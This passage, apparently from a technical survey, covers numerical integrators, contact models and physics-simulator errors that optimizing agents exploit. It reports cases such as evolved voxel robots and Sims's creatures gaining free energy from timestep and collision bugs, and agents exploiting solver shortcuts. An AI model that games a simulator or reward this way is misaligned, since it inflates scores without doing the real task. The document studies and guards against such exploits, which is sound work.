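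Reducing the timestep won't change this behavior, which isn't necessarily an error. A real motor that held its force for 20 milliseconds would do the same and have to supply the energy. It becomes a simulator error if the real robot updates its forces more often. On the Unitree G1 humanoid that Bhatt and colleagues used, for example, the controller sends target joint positions, and a faster controller inside the robot adjusts the motors to follow them.

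Simulators and real robots also often differ in latency. In MuJoCo, a command can take effect at the same instant as the state it depends on, while a real robot needs time to measure its state, compute the command and send it. This delay acts like negative damping on a spring-like controller. A delay of *d* seconds reduces the damping ratio, which is 1 for a joint that settles without bouncing, by roughly *wd*/2, where *w* is the joint's natural frequency. At *w* = 20 rad/s, the 20-millisecond motor delay that Singh fitted for ANYmal D would reduce the ratio by about 0.2. A joint with a ratio of 0.15 would therefore settle in a simulator without delay but swing more and more widely on the robot.

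### What studies of the control rate have found

Several studies have varied the control rate, but mainly to see how it affects learning. They usually change the action repeat, which is the number of simulator steps for which the agent keeps each action. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that frequent decisions allow a wider range of behaviour, but the agent needs more data to learn from them. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) points out that at very high rates each action has almost no effect, so the agent can't easily tell which actions were good.

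The best rate varies with the task:

| Study | What it varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach* (2019) | Control intervals of 0.5, 10 and 100 per cent of the period at which a simulated flow shed vortices | Learning worked only at about 10 per cent |
| *Learning to Locomote* (2020) | Action repeat for bodies in the PyBullet engine | A repeat of 1 was best for Walker and Hopper; HalfCheetah was not very sensitive |
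| *Dream to Control* (2019) | Action repeat for an agent that learns a model of its environment | A repeat of 2 worked best across tasks, with only two random seeds |
| *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) | Action repeat, averaged over ten random seeds | It had a significant effect on learning and final reward |

These results don't show which rate is physically realistic. In *Learning to Locomote*, a larger repeat also meant fewer learning updates for the same amount of simulation, so the control rate wasn't the only thing that changed. A rate may also give a higher score because it makes an exploit easier. *Towards Automatic Actor-Critic Solutions to Continuous Control* (2021) calls the default rate in many environments arbitrary and lets the agent choose how long to repeat an action. That may help the agent learn, but if the result has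 to work on a robot, the agent should choose only among rates the robot can use.

Bhatt and colleagues recently used a timestep of 5 milliseconds and four timesteps per decision, which gives 50 decisions a second. The resulting behaviours transferred to a real G1, although the hardware tests were qualitative. The rule *h* = 2/*w* would put the stability limit for this timestep at 400 rad/s, or about 64 swings a second, but their simulator, Isaac Sim, may have a different limit.

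### Errors between the points of a planned trajectory

Some trajectory optimizers choose the whole path at once instead of stepping through time. In direct collocation, the optimizer enforces the equations of motion only at selected moments, called collocation points. MuJoCo supports a version of this approach in which the optimizer chooses a sequence of positions, differentiates them to get velocities and accelerations, and computes the forces needed to produce that motion. With either method, the motion between the points can be wrong without violating any of the optimizer's constraints.

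For example, an optimizer might have to move a bead along a frictionless wire, shaped into smooth hills half a metre high and one metre apart, with as little motor force as possible. It enforces the equations of motion only at collocation points half a second apart. It can plan for the bead to move at a steady 2 metres per second, so that every collocation point falls at the bottom of a valley. The wire is level there, so gravity causes no acceleration along it, and the plan satisfies every equation with no motor force.

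A real bead at that speed would climb only about 20 centimetres before rolling back. It would need more than 3.1 metres per second at the bottom to get over the hill. The optimizer gets the bead across without that speed by placing its points so that the hills fall between them.

The usual fix is mesh refinement. After finding a plan, the program checks the equations between the collocation points, adds more points where the error is large and solves the problem again. Checking only one point in each gap may not be enough. Halfway between the valleys, the bead is at the top of a hill, where the wire is also level, so the error there is zero. A quarter of the way across, the planned acceleration is zero, but gravity should be slowing the bead's horizontal motion at about 4.4 metres per second squared.

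The engineer has to repeat the check after every new solution, because the optimizer may move the error to another part of the path where the points are still far apart. The engineer should also run the planned forces through an ordinary simulation with a small timestep, starting from the same state. In this example, that simulation would show the bead rolling back down the first hill.

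## Integrators that conserve energy and momentum

A smaller timestep reduces forward Euler's energy gain but never removes it. Other integrators remove it with an update rule that exactly conserves some quantity at every timestep, however long the run. That quantity may be momentum, energy, or only something close to energy. In the last case, an optimizer may still be able to exploit the remaining energy error.

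### Symplectic Euler and Störmer–Verlet

For the 1 kg mass on a spring, with position *q* and momentum *p* (equal to its velocity, since the mass is 1), symplectic Euler is:

new *p* = *p* − *hw*²*q*

new *q* = *q* + *h* × new *p*

The only change from forward Euler is that the mass moves with its new momentum instead of its old one. This is enough to conserve the quantity

*C* = *p*² + *w*²*q*² − *hw*²*pq*

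To check this, write *p*′ and *q*′ for the new values. After the update, *C* is *p*′² + *w*²*q*′(*q*′ − *hp*′). The bracket equals *q*, so this is *p*′² + *w*²*qq*′. Substituting *q*′ = *q* + *hp*′ gives *p*′(*p*′ + *hw*²*q*) + *w*²*q*². The bracket now equals *p*, which leaves *pp*′ + *w*²*q*². Substituting *p*′ = *p* − *hw*²*q* then gives the original *C*.

The first two terms of *C* add up to twice the energy *E*, and the third never exceeds *hwE* in magnitude. The energy therefore stays between *C*/(2 + *hw*) and *C*/(2 − *hw*). If the mass starts at rest with *h* = 0.01 s and *w* = 10 rad/s, its energy stays between 95 and 105 per cent of the starting value indefinitely. At *w* = 50 rad/s, the range is 80 to 133 per cent.

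These bounds hold only while *hw* is below 2, a threshold Kobayashi also finds in *Anomaly in Symplectic Integrator*. Above it, *C* is still exactly constant, but its third term can cancel the first two, so *p* and *q* can both grow without limit. At *hw* = 2.1, the energy soon grows about 3.5-fold per update. An optimizer that can put a light enough part on a stiff enough joint can therefore still get free energy from this integrator.

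The Störmer–Verlet method applies half the change in momentum, moves the mass, and then applies the other half using the force at the new position. It can reuse that force in the next update, so it needs about as much computation as symplectic Euler. On the spring it conserves *p*² + *w*²(1 − *h*²*w*²/4)*q*². At *w* = 10 the energy varies by only 0.25%, though the stability limit is still *hw* = 2. Newton used the method in the *Principia* to prove Kepler's second law, as Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003) recount in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*.

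Both methods are symplectic. For one moving part, this means that when they update every state in a patch of the position–momentum plane, the patch may change shape but keeps its area, as it would in real frictionless mechanics. Symplectic Euler preserves area because each of its two update equations slides points parallel to one axis, like pushing a deck of cards sideways. Forward Euler multiplies the area by 1 + *h*²*w*² at every update. With more moving parts, symplectic methods preserve the sum of the areas of the patch's projections onto each part's position–momentum plane.

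### Why the energy error stays bounded

Most systems have no simple formula like *C*, but backward error analysis explains why symplectic methods still work on them. It looks for a different set of equations that the simulated path solves almost exactly, rather than measuring how far that path is from the true one. These equations are the true ones plus corrections in powers of *h*.

For a symplectic method, the corrections also come from an energy function. The simulator therefore very nearly solves a slightly different conservative system, and it nearly conserves that system's "modified energy". Since the modified energy is close to the true energy, the true energy can only oscillate around it. For the spring, *C* serves as the modified energy.

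The series of corrections usually diverges, so mathematicians cut it off at the best point, which leaves an exponentially small error. By Hairer and colleagues' theorem, the energy error of Störmer–Verlet stays proportional to *h*² for a time that grows exponentially with 1/*h*. The error of a non-symplectic method generally grows in proportion to elapsed time, according to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021).

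The theorem has conditions:

- The timestep is constant.
- The forces come from an energy function and vary smoothly (the exponential version needs them to be analytic, which is stricter).
- The motion stays within a bounded region.
- The timestep is small compared with the fastest vibration.

Simulations often break the last condition without becoming unstable. Hairer and colleagues say that molecular simulations routinely use *hw* of about ½, a value at which the "exponentially small" error may not be small. They tried this value on a chain of six masses joined by alternating soft and stiff springs, and the energy still held steady over 7,500 time units. To explain this, they needed a separate theorem that covers only time averages and excludes certain resonant timesteps.

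### Momentum from symmetry

Variational integrators are derived from the action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. In conservative mechanics, a body's path makes the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. Most integrators start from the equations of motion that follow from this principle. A variational integrator instead replaces the action with a sum over timesteps and derives the update from that sum. *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators* (Marsden and West, 2001) reviews the approach and shows that it covers many existing methods, including Störmer–Verlet.

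The benefit comes from Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a system to a conserved quantity. The system conserves linear momentum if moving everything sideways leaves the action unchanged, and angular momentum if rotating everything does. The same proof works for the sum over timesteps. Apart from rounding errors, a floating creature simulated this way can't start drifting or build up angular momentum by moving its limbs. It can still turn by changing shape, as a falling cat does.

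Most integrators conserve linear momentum, as Hairer and colleagues point out. Angular momentum is harder to conserve, and in their orbiting-planet example it drifts under explicit Runge–Kutta methods. A floor or gravity removes some of the symmetries behind these conservation laws. A walking robot on level ground exchanges momentum with the floor at every step, so its total momentum is not a constant that the integrator could conserve.

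### Exact energy and the Ge–Marsden theorem

Ge and Marsden showed in 1988 that a symplectic integrator generally can't also conserve the true energy exactly. Their theorem assumes a fixed timestep, a conservative system whose laws don't change with time, and no conserved quantity other than energy once the symmetries have been factored out. Under those assumptions, an integrator with both properties must follow the system's exact paths, though possibly at the wrong speed, and for most systems nobody has a formula for those paths.

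*Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. A symplectic integrator follows the motion generated by a modified energy. If it also conserves the true energy, each energy stays constant along the motion that the other generates. Because the system has no other independent conserved quantity, the modified energy must be a function of the true one, and so the two energies generate motion along the same paths.

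The implicit midpoint rule, which uses the average of the old and new states, is symplectic, and a frictionless spring is simple enough that the rule also conserves its energy exactly. The simulated spring follows the right path a little too slowly, which the theorem allows. On a pendulum, the rule does not conserve energy exactly.

The designer therefore has to choose between symplectic-momentum methods, whose energy oscillates, and energy-momentum methods, which give up the symplectic property. According to *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018), Simo and his collaborators developed energy-momentum integrators.

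Discrete-gradient methods show how exact energy conservation can work. For a unit mass with potential energy *V*(*q*), one such method is:

new *q* = *q* + *h*(*p* + new *p*)/2

new *p* = *p* − *h*[*V*(new *q*) − *V*(*q*)]/(new *q* − *q*)

The force is now the change in potential energy divided by the distance moved. Multiplying the change in momentum by the average momentum gives the change in kinetic energy, and the distance cancels, leaving exactly *V*(*q*) − *V*(new *q*). Total energy therefore stays constant for any timestep size, even when *hw* is above 2, so an agent can't gain energy by using a light part on a stiff joint. The method is implicit, so it requires extra computation.

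Some researchers have tried to get around the theorem by choosing each timestep to conserve energy. *Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) explains that such methods are symplectic only in an extended sense that includes time and energy as coordinates. Shibberu, in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, argues that the theorem still applies in this extended setting, and shows that the equations have no solution at some states, however small the timestep. This could be a serious practical problem in a search that visits millions of states.

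### How the integrators compare

The spring allows an exact comparison. The table gives the energy as a multiple of its starting value, with *h* = 0.01 s and the mass starting at rest. Where the table gives a range, the energy oscillates within it.

| Integrator | *w* = 10, ten seconds | *w* = 50, ten seconds | *w* = 50, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 21,000 | about 10⁹⁷ | Overflow |
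| Implicit Euler | 1/21,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| RK4 | 0.99999 | 0.81 | 0.000003 |
| Symplectic Euler | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.33 | 0.80 to 1.33 |
| Störmer–Verlet | 0.9975 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Implicit midpoint, fully solved | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RK4 works very well for slow motion and short runs. At *w* = 50, it loses energy too slowly to notice on screen, but after ten minutes almost none is left.

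West (2004), in *Variational Integrators*, found a similar trade-off when measuring the long-run average kinetic energy of a lattice of masses and nonlinear springs. On a linear version of the lattice, with a known answer, a first-order variational method took less computation than RK4 for an acceptable error of 1 or 5 per cent. RK4 took less at higher precision, but a fourth-order variational method took less than either.

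Long-run averages can be accurate even when the individual path isn't. Hairer and colleagues used Störmer–Verlet to simulate seven argon atoms for 10,000 steps. Two averages that should agree in theory were 217.1 and 217.8.

### Why conservation doesn't mean accuracy

Checking that energy and momentum are conserved can rule out only some wrong trajectories. An update that left every body's position and velocity unchanged would conserve both exactly, even if the bodies should be moving.

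Timing errors are still common with these integrators. On the spring with *w* = 50 and *h* = 0.01 s, symplectic Euler oscillates about 1 per cent too fast. After roughly six seconds, the simulated mass is at one end of its swing when the real one is at the other, even though the energy is still within its usual range. This error matters more than the energy error for a robot that has to catch a ball or put a foot down at the right moment.

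The orientation of a simulated path can also drift. When Hairer and colleagues simulated a planet with Störmer–Verlet, the method conserved angular momentum exactly and kept the energy error small. But another conserved quantity, which sets the direction of the orbit's long axis, drifted steadily, so the ellipse slowly turned when it should have stayed still. On regular, non-chaotic systems, the position error of symplectic methods grows in proportion to time under suitable conditions, while that of general methods grows with the square of time.

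### Where optimizers get around the guarantee

The guarantees so far apply to a system with no control inputs, but an optimizer usually controls motors, and it can use them to extract energy from symplectic Euler.

Suppose a motor can change the spring's stiffness between 100 and 120 newtons per metre. The controller stiffens the spring as the mass moves inwards and softens it again when the mass reaches the same distance on the other side. In reality, the motor recovers all the energy it used to stiffen the spring when it softens it again. In the simulator, symplectic Euler in effect applies every new stiffness half a timestep too early. Each change of stiffness also changes the *hw*²*pq* term in *C*, and with the controller's timing both changes add energy. At *h* = 0.01 s, each pair of switches can increase the energy by up to about 2 per cent, so the energy can nearly double in ten seconds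 although the motor has done no net work.

The same trick gains the agent nothing under Störmer–Verlet, whose conserved quantity has no *pq* term. An engineer could switch to Störmer–Verlet without slowing the simulator much, but other schedules of motor commands might still work against it.

**Adaptive timesteps** cause a similar problem. *C* depends on *h*, so every change of timestep changes the quantity the simulator conserves. On the same spring, switching between 5 and 10 milliseconds at the most favourable moments can add as much as 5 per cent to the energy per pair of switches. The engine picks the timestep in response to the motion, which the controller influences. *Variable time step integration with symplectic methods* (Hairer, 1997) reports that standard variable-step implementations lose all the long-run advantages of symplectic methods, and proposes a way to vary the step that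 keeps them. *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics* (2019) points out that discrete-gradient methods can also conserve energy exactly with a varying timestep.

West's asynchronous variational integrators give each element of a flexible body its own timestep, so the smallest element no longer requires tiny timesteps for the whole body.

**Stopping the solver early** affects every implicit method. Suppose an engine solves the implicit midpoint rule by using the old state as its first guess at the new one, then repeatedly improving the guess. On the spring with *w* = 50, stopping after one pass gives exactly forward Euler, with its 25 per cent energy gain per update. Two passes give a gain of 1.6 per cent per update, or nearly fivefold in a second. With three passes the spring loses energy instead. If the engine limits the number of passes to save time, an optimizer can search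 for motions that need more. The engineer should log how far the solver is from convergence and treat a high score with poor convergence as suspect.

When friction or damping removes energy from a system, the simulated energy should fall too, but a good integrator can still avoid adding its own error to that loss. West compared a second-order variational method with RK4 on a system that slowly lost energy, and the variational method followed the true decay more closely. But West expects variational methods to have little benefit where motors, friction and other non-conservative forces dominate, as they do in most walking robots.

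Ordinary symplectic methods guarantee good energy behavior only when forces are smooth, but contact forces appear suddenly when bodies touch. The guarantee therefore no longer applies during collisions, which is when many creatures gain energy. Fetecau, Marsden, Ortiz and West extended variational integrators to collisions in 2003, and West describes the results as the first geometric integrators for non-smooth motion. Cirak and West then used the same ideas in large simulations of colliding shells and solids.

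### What robotics engines do by default

MuJoCo's default method, called Euler, updates the velocities first and then moves the bodies with the new ones. The simple form of symplectic Euler does the same, but it is symplectic only when the mass is constant and the force depends on position alone. MuJoCo describes a robot by its joint angles, and an arm is harder to swing stretched out than folded, so its effective mass changes. In such cases, Hairer and colleagues' general version of symplectic Euler requires solving an implicit equation, which MuJoCo's default doesn't do. This probably helps explain why the complicated pendulum in the previous section diverged under the default method.

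None of MuJoCo's established integrators is an energy-momentum or variational integrator, so an engineer using the engine for a search shouldn't assume that it conserves energy by construction.

### Learned energy functions

Researchers have also built conservation into learned simulators. A Hamiltonian neural network learns an energy function of position and momentum, and the simulator computes motion from that function's derivatives. A Lagrangian neural network learns the Lagrangian, the function whose integral over time is the action, so it does not require known momenta. For both networks, exact solutions of the equations conserve the *learned* energy as long as the learned function does not depend explicitly on time.

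If researchers fit a network to accurate data through symplectic Euler, the best fit is a distorted version of the true energy that cancels the integrator's error. *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* uses this distortion deliberately so that the simulator can be accurate even at a large timestep. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) instead corrects the learned function after training to bring it closer to the true energy. Without that correction, halving the timestep can make the predictions worse, because the network has learned to cancel the error of the original timestep. An engineer running the replay test could mistake this for an exploit.

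Built-in structure helps most with long, nearly frictionless motion, where it prevents steady energy drift. It helps much less with a robot whose motors and contacts continually change its energy. It also can't make up for missing data. If the network overestimates the energy stored in a certain crouch, the simulated robot can spring out of it too fast even though the learned energy stays constant.

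## Handling contact and penetration

Integrators' energy guarantees don't cover sudden collisions, so a simulated body's energy after landing depends mostly on the engine's contact method. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that a contact model is meant to stop surfaces from passing through each other and to remove energy when they slide. Simulating the atoms behind these effects would take too much computation for a whole robot, so engines approximate the effects with simpler rules.

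### Penalty springs

The simplest rule lets bodies overlap and pushes them apart with a spring:

contact force = *k* × overlap

Most engines add a damping term to the spring force that pushes overlapping bodies apart. This force limits how far a body at rest sinks (0.1 mm for 1 kg on a spring of 100,000 N/m), but not how deep a fast body can go between updates.

Suppose a 1 kg body hits this surface at 5 m/s. A real spring of that stiffness would stop it within 1.6 cm and send it back at 5 m/s in about 10 milliseconds. With *h* = 0.01 s, the simulator updates the body only once in that time. A body that was just touching the surface at one update is 5 cm deep at the next, before any force has acted. The spring then pushes with 5,000 N for a whole timestep, an impulse of 50 N·s, so the body leaves at 45 m/s and its kinetic energy rises from 12.5 J to 1,012.5 J. Here *hw* is about 3.2, above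 the stability limit of 2.

The gain depends on when the body arrives. A body that is 1 cm deep when the simulator first detects it leaves at 5 m/s, the correct speed, but one that is 2 cm deep leaves at 15 m/s. A creature that can shift its landing by a few milliseconds can therefore leave faster, and an optimizer will keep the creatures whose timing produces the extra speed.

With *h* = 0.001 s, the body is at most 5 mm deep when the engine first detects contact, and it stays in contact for about ten updates. If the engine updates velocity before position, as most do, the body leaves with 12.4 to 12.6 J, depending on when during a time step it touched.

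### Cheney's vibrating robots

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels. Some voxels worked as muscles, swelling and shrinking by up to 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, with a population of 30 robots.

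Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit from this work. To save computation, the simulator estimated how finely it had to simulate each robot from its number of voxels, so robots with fewer voxels got longer timesteps. The robots evolved to have only a few voxels, which made the timestep so long that their lowest voxels could sink into the ground between updates without the simulator detecting a collision. The engine then pushed these voxels out with a large upward force. This gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

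The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the timestep calculation to reduce penetration. Only the timestep change addresses the cause. Raising the minimum size removes one way to get a long timestep, and extra damping absorbs the spurious energy but also weakens legitimate bounces.

The robots ran in a simulator called VoxCad. Hiller and Lipson (2014), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, explain that its floor is only as stiff as the voxel touching it, because a stiffer floor would require a shorter timestep. They accept that this causes "significant floor penetration in some cases". Their published rule sets the timestep from the stiffest connection between voxels, not the number of voxels, so the rule in the anecdote probably came from another version or from code added for the evolution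 runs.

Under both rules, the candidate's own body determines how accurately it is tested. Giving every candidate the same timestep, short enough for the most demanding body the search allows, is safer, but the simpler bodies then take longer to simulate.

### Velocity constraints and Baumgarte correction

Many engines constrain the velocity instead of using a spring. They apply just enough impulse to stop two touching bodies from approaching. The 1 kg body would receive 5 N·s and stop. This can't add energy, but it leaves the body 5 cm inside the floor.

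Baumgarte stabilization corrects the position by asking for some outward speed:

separation speed ≥ *β* × overlap / *h*

Each update then removes a fraction *β* of the overlap. With *β* = 0.2, the body in the example leaves at 1 m/s. With *β* = 1, it leaves at 5 m/s, so even a lump of clay would bounce.

A body that sinks in by its own motion overlaps by at most its speed times *h*, so Baumgarte correction returns at most *β* times the original speed. But some overlaps have other causes, such as a body plan that puts two limbs in the same place. Five centimetres of such overlap pushes the bodies apart at 1 m/s when *h* = 0.01 s and at 10 m/s when *h* = 0.001 s, so a smaller timestep makes the error worse. An engineer who halves the timestep during a replay and sees the score rise should suspect the position correction.

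Some engines move the bodies apart without giving them any velocity. This avoids the kick, but lifting a 1 kg body 5 cm out of the floor still gives it half a joule of potential energy. Before scoring began, Sims ran a short simulation to push overlapping body parts apart and discarded any creature whose parts still overlapped.

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial engine, MathEngine, that used Baumgarte stabilization. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports a typical timestep of 0.05 s, which is very long for fast limbs. Despite limits on joint forces, some creatures evolved movements so violent that the contact and joint solver failed to converge, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped any creature whose parts moved too fast or that triggered too many of the engine's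 warnings. They expected any evolutionary system to need such checks, whichever engine it used.

### Complementarity solvers

For each contact, a complementarity solver requires

0 ≤ *f* ⊥ *v* ≥ 0

where *f* is the normal force, *v* is the separation speed at the end of the update, and the symbol ⊥ means that their product is zero. Either the bodies separate and the force is zero, or the force acts and they don't separate.

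The solver also needs to know how each force changes the motion at every contact. Beker and colleagues write this as

*v* = *v*₀ + *Gfh*

where *v*₀ is the speed without contact forces and *G*, the Delassus matrix, gives the change in speed at each contact per unit of impulse. For one free body hitting a floor squarely, *G* is 1/*m*. If *P* is the impulse *fh*, the contact changes the kinetic energy by *Pv* − ½*GP*². The first term is zero by the complementarity rule, so the contact can only remove energy. For the 1 kg body, it removes ½ × 5² = 12.5 J, which is all of it. The same reasoning covers many contacts and ordinary friction, as long as the solver finds an exact solution and adds neither bounce nor position correction.

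Friction makes the exact contact problem non-convex, so many engines solve a convex relaxation instead. Beker and colleagues warn that this can cause lift-off and creep. Lift-off means that a sliding body floats above the floor. In one common relaxation, its height is the time step *h* times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, so a foot sliding at 2 m/s with a coefficient of 0.5 and *h* = 0.01 s would float 1 cm up. Creep means that an object slides slowly when friction should hold it still.

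Some engines also simplify the friction limit. The real limit is the same in every direction, so the allowed forces form a cone. An engine that replaces the cone with a four-sided pyramid inside it loses up to 29 per cent of the grip in some directions. If the engine limits friction separately along two axes, the diagonal grip is up to 41 per cent too strong. A creature could evolve to push off along the diagonals, and the researcher might never notice that the extra grip was the reason.

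*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the main contact models and solvers used in robotics. It found that some common approximations and algorithms can "severely widen the reality gap", the difference between behaviour in simulation and on a real robot.

### MuJoCo's soft constraints

MuJoCo treats contact more like a damped spring, but it sets the acceleration rather than the force, so the same settings suit light and heavy bodies. Leaving out some further scaling, a critically damped contact aims for

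outward acceleration = overlap/*τ*² + 2 × inward speed/*τ*

where *τ* is the time constant. With MuJoCo's default *τ* of 0.02 s and *h* = 0.01 s, the body that is 5 cm deep gets 625 m/s² for one update and leaves at 1.25 m/s. By default, MuJoCo doesn't accept a *τ* shorter than two timesteps, which keeps it away from the instability in the penalty example.

The drawback is deeper penetration, which increases with speed as well as force. Even with a tiny timestep, a body arriving at 5 m/s would sink 3.7 cm.

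Here is what each rule does with the same 1 kg body, first detected 5 cm deep and moving inward at 5 m/s, with *h* = 0.01 s:

| Rule | Speed on leaving | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty spring, *k* = 100,000 N/m | 45 m/s | 1,012.5 J |
| Velocity constraint or complementarity, no position correction | 0 (stays 5 cm deep) | 0 |
| Baumgarte, *β* = 0.2 | 1 m/s | 0.5 J |
| Baumgarte, *β* = 1 | 5 m/s | 12.5 J |
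| Soft constraint, *τ* = 0.02 s | 1.25 m/s | 0.8 J |

### Tunnelling

None of these rules helps if the simulator never detects the overlap. A body can pass through a wall undetected, or "tunnel", if it travels farther in one timestep than its own thickness plus the wall's. For a 2 cm ball and a 1 cm wall, that distance is 3 cm, so the ball can tunnel at speeds above 3 m/s when *h* = 0.01 s and above 30 m/s when *h* = 0.001 s.

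At 5 m/s and the longer timestep, the ball moves 5 cm per update. If its starting distance is random, it passes through the wall undetected 40 per cent of the time. In another 30 per cent of cases, the simulator first detects contact when the ball's centre is already past the middle of the wall. A solver that pushes bodies out by the shortest route then ejects the ball on the far side. The wall therefore fails to stop 70 per cent of balls, and an agent that can adjust its run-up by 2 or 3 centimetres can get through every time.

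**Continuous collision detection** checks the path between updates as well as the end points. For a ball moving straight at a wall, the time to impact is the gap divided by the approach speed, and if this is less than the timestep *h*, the engine stops the ball at the wall. Many engines assume the path is straight, so the tip of a spinning bar, which follows an arc, can still pass through something. Engines may also limit the number of impacts per update, and a body wedged between several others can exceed the limit. If the engine stops a body at impact and discards the rest of the timestep, the body loses time at every collision.

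Sims used a related method in which the simulator went back and shortened the timestep if a new overlap was deeper than a set tolerance. Event-driven simulators go further and compute when each contact begins and ends. Beker and colleagues say this can be more accurate but usually takes much more computation, so most robotics engines don't do it.

**Incremental Potential Contact** prevents overlap by adding an energy barrier around every surface. When the gap *d* falls below a small distance *a*, the barrier energy is proportional to

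−(*d* − *a*)² ln(*d*/*a*)

This is zero at *d* = *a* and grows without limit as the gap closes. At each update, an optimizer inside the simulator searches for positions that balance the barrier against the bodies' inertia and other forces. It uses continuous collision detection to stop every trial movement before the surfaces meet, so bodies that start apart never touch.

For rigid bodies, the method guarantees that no step ends in an intersection. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with PhysX and MuJoCo on this point. The method doesn't guarantee correct energy, and implementations often use implicit Euler, which damps motion artificially. Surfaces also start to repel each other slightly before they touch. Each update takes much more computation, which matters in a search with millions of trials.

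### False overlaps and caps on separation speed

Zhou and colleagues studied cases in which the engine falsely detects an overlap. In one attempt they describe, a robot had to put a can in a basket. After the robot released the can inside the basket, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one 4-millisecond timestep. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

They replayed recorded episodes exactly and reran them with one solver setting changed. In 99 such events, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. In the 35 episodes they traced, the pieces of can and basket wall were a median of 15 mm apart. PhysX 5.3.1 had treated small triangles in the thin wall as having no area, which caused an error in its distance calculation. The engine then removed the whole false overlap in one 4 ms step. Moving 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4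 m/s, close to the measured median change of 4.4 m/s.

Using the threshold from a later PhysX version reduced the number of scripted demonstrations with an ejection from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a bowl-stacking task. These robots lost points because of the error, so it wasn't an exploit. But 19 successful episodes also contained an ejection, and on the can task an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket. A search that rewarded throwing could therefore favor placing cans against thin walls.

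An engine can limit this damage by capping the speed at which it separates overlapping bodies. Zhou and colleagues put the can in 300 resting positions in the basket, without a robot, and counted how often it flew at least 4 cm at 1 m/s or more:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s |
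| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant 20 ms (default) | 5% | 0.6 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 2.0 m/s |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, presumably because the solver removed a nonexistent overlap more completely. Shortening MuJoCo's time constant, which an engineer might do to stop bodies sinking into walls, made ejections much more common.

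A cap can also cause problems. At 0.1 m/s, the engine took about 170 milliseconds to clear the overlap, and another force can push the body deeper in that time. When Zhou and colleagues ran new episodes with the cap on, one robot controller's success rate at stacking three bowls rose from 76 to 100 per cent. But its success rate at putting other objects in a basket fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent, and a second controller's fell from 95 to 45.5 per cent. The cap evidently changed something the robots needed, so repairing the false contact was the better solution here.

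A cap also leaves a little spurious energy for an optimizer to exploit. A 1 kg creature that leaves the floor at a cap of 1 m/s gains half a joule from the error, or 5 watts if it vibrates ten times a second. At a cap of 0.1 m/s, the same vibration yields only 0.05 watts.

### Sims's jumpers and the shape of contact

When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some learned to exploit an error in the collision code. Lehman and colleagues report that striking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way triggered the error, which threw the creature impossibly high into the air.

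Nobody seems to have recorded exactly what the error was, but corners are a likely place for one. The contact code has to choose a point and a direction for the force, and at a corner a tiny movement can change the direction completely. If the direction is wrong, a better contact solver can't correct it. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Kenny Erleben of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct information in every test.

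A momentum check would help diagnose this exploit. When two parts of the same creature collide, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so the collision can't move the creature's centre of mass by itself. If a self-strike lifts the creature without extra force from the ground, the simulation has violated conservation of momentum. If the parts instead spring apart and push too hard on the floor, momentum may be conserved even though energy isn't.

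Simplified collision shapes can also change what an agent learns, even when they add no energy. Many engines use convex shapes for collisions, and a single convex shape around a drawer handle fills in the gap where fingers should go. *Real-IKEA* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent trained with such handles learned to pinch them and pull. With more accurate handles, it learned to hook a finger through the loop. In a related test, a published grasping method opened drawers with knobs in 69 per cent of attempts when the drawers slid smoothly, but never when resistance was high. These results come from simulation, so they don't show how much the shape error matters on a real drawer.

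### Errors in the contact laws

A perfect solver can still create energy if the contact law is wrong. Newton's law of restitution sets the separation speed of two contact points to a fixed fraction *e* of their approach speed. Any *e* up to 1 adds no energy to a ball dropped straight down, but it may add energy when there is friction and the body can spin.

For example, a uniform rod with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 2 metres leans at 45 degrees. It moves without spinning, at 1 m/s downward and 0.6 m/s sideways in the direction it leans. Its lower end hits a floor with *e* = 0.9 and a friction coefficient of 0.5. Under Newton's law, the tip must rise at 0.9 m/s after the impact, and friction is strong enough to stop it sliding. The required impulse is 0.96 N·s upward and 0.34 N·s forward, which increases the rod's kinetic energy from 0.68 J to 0.73 J.

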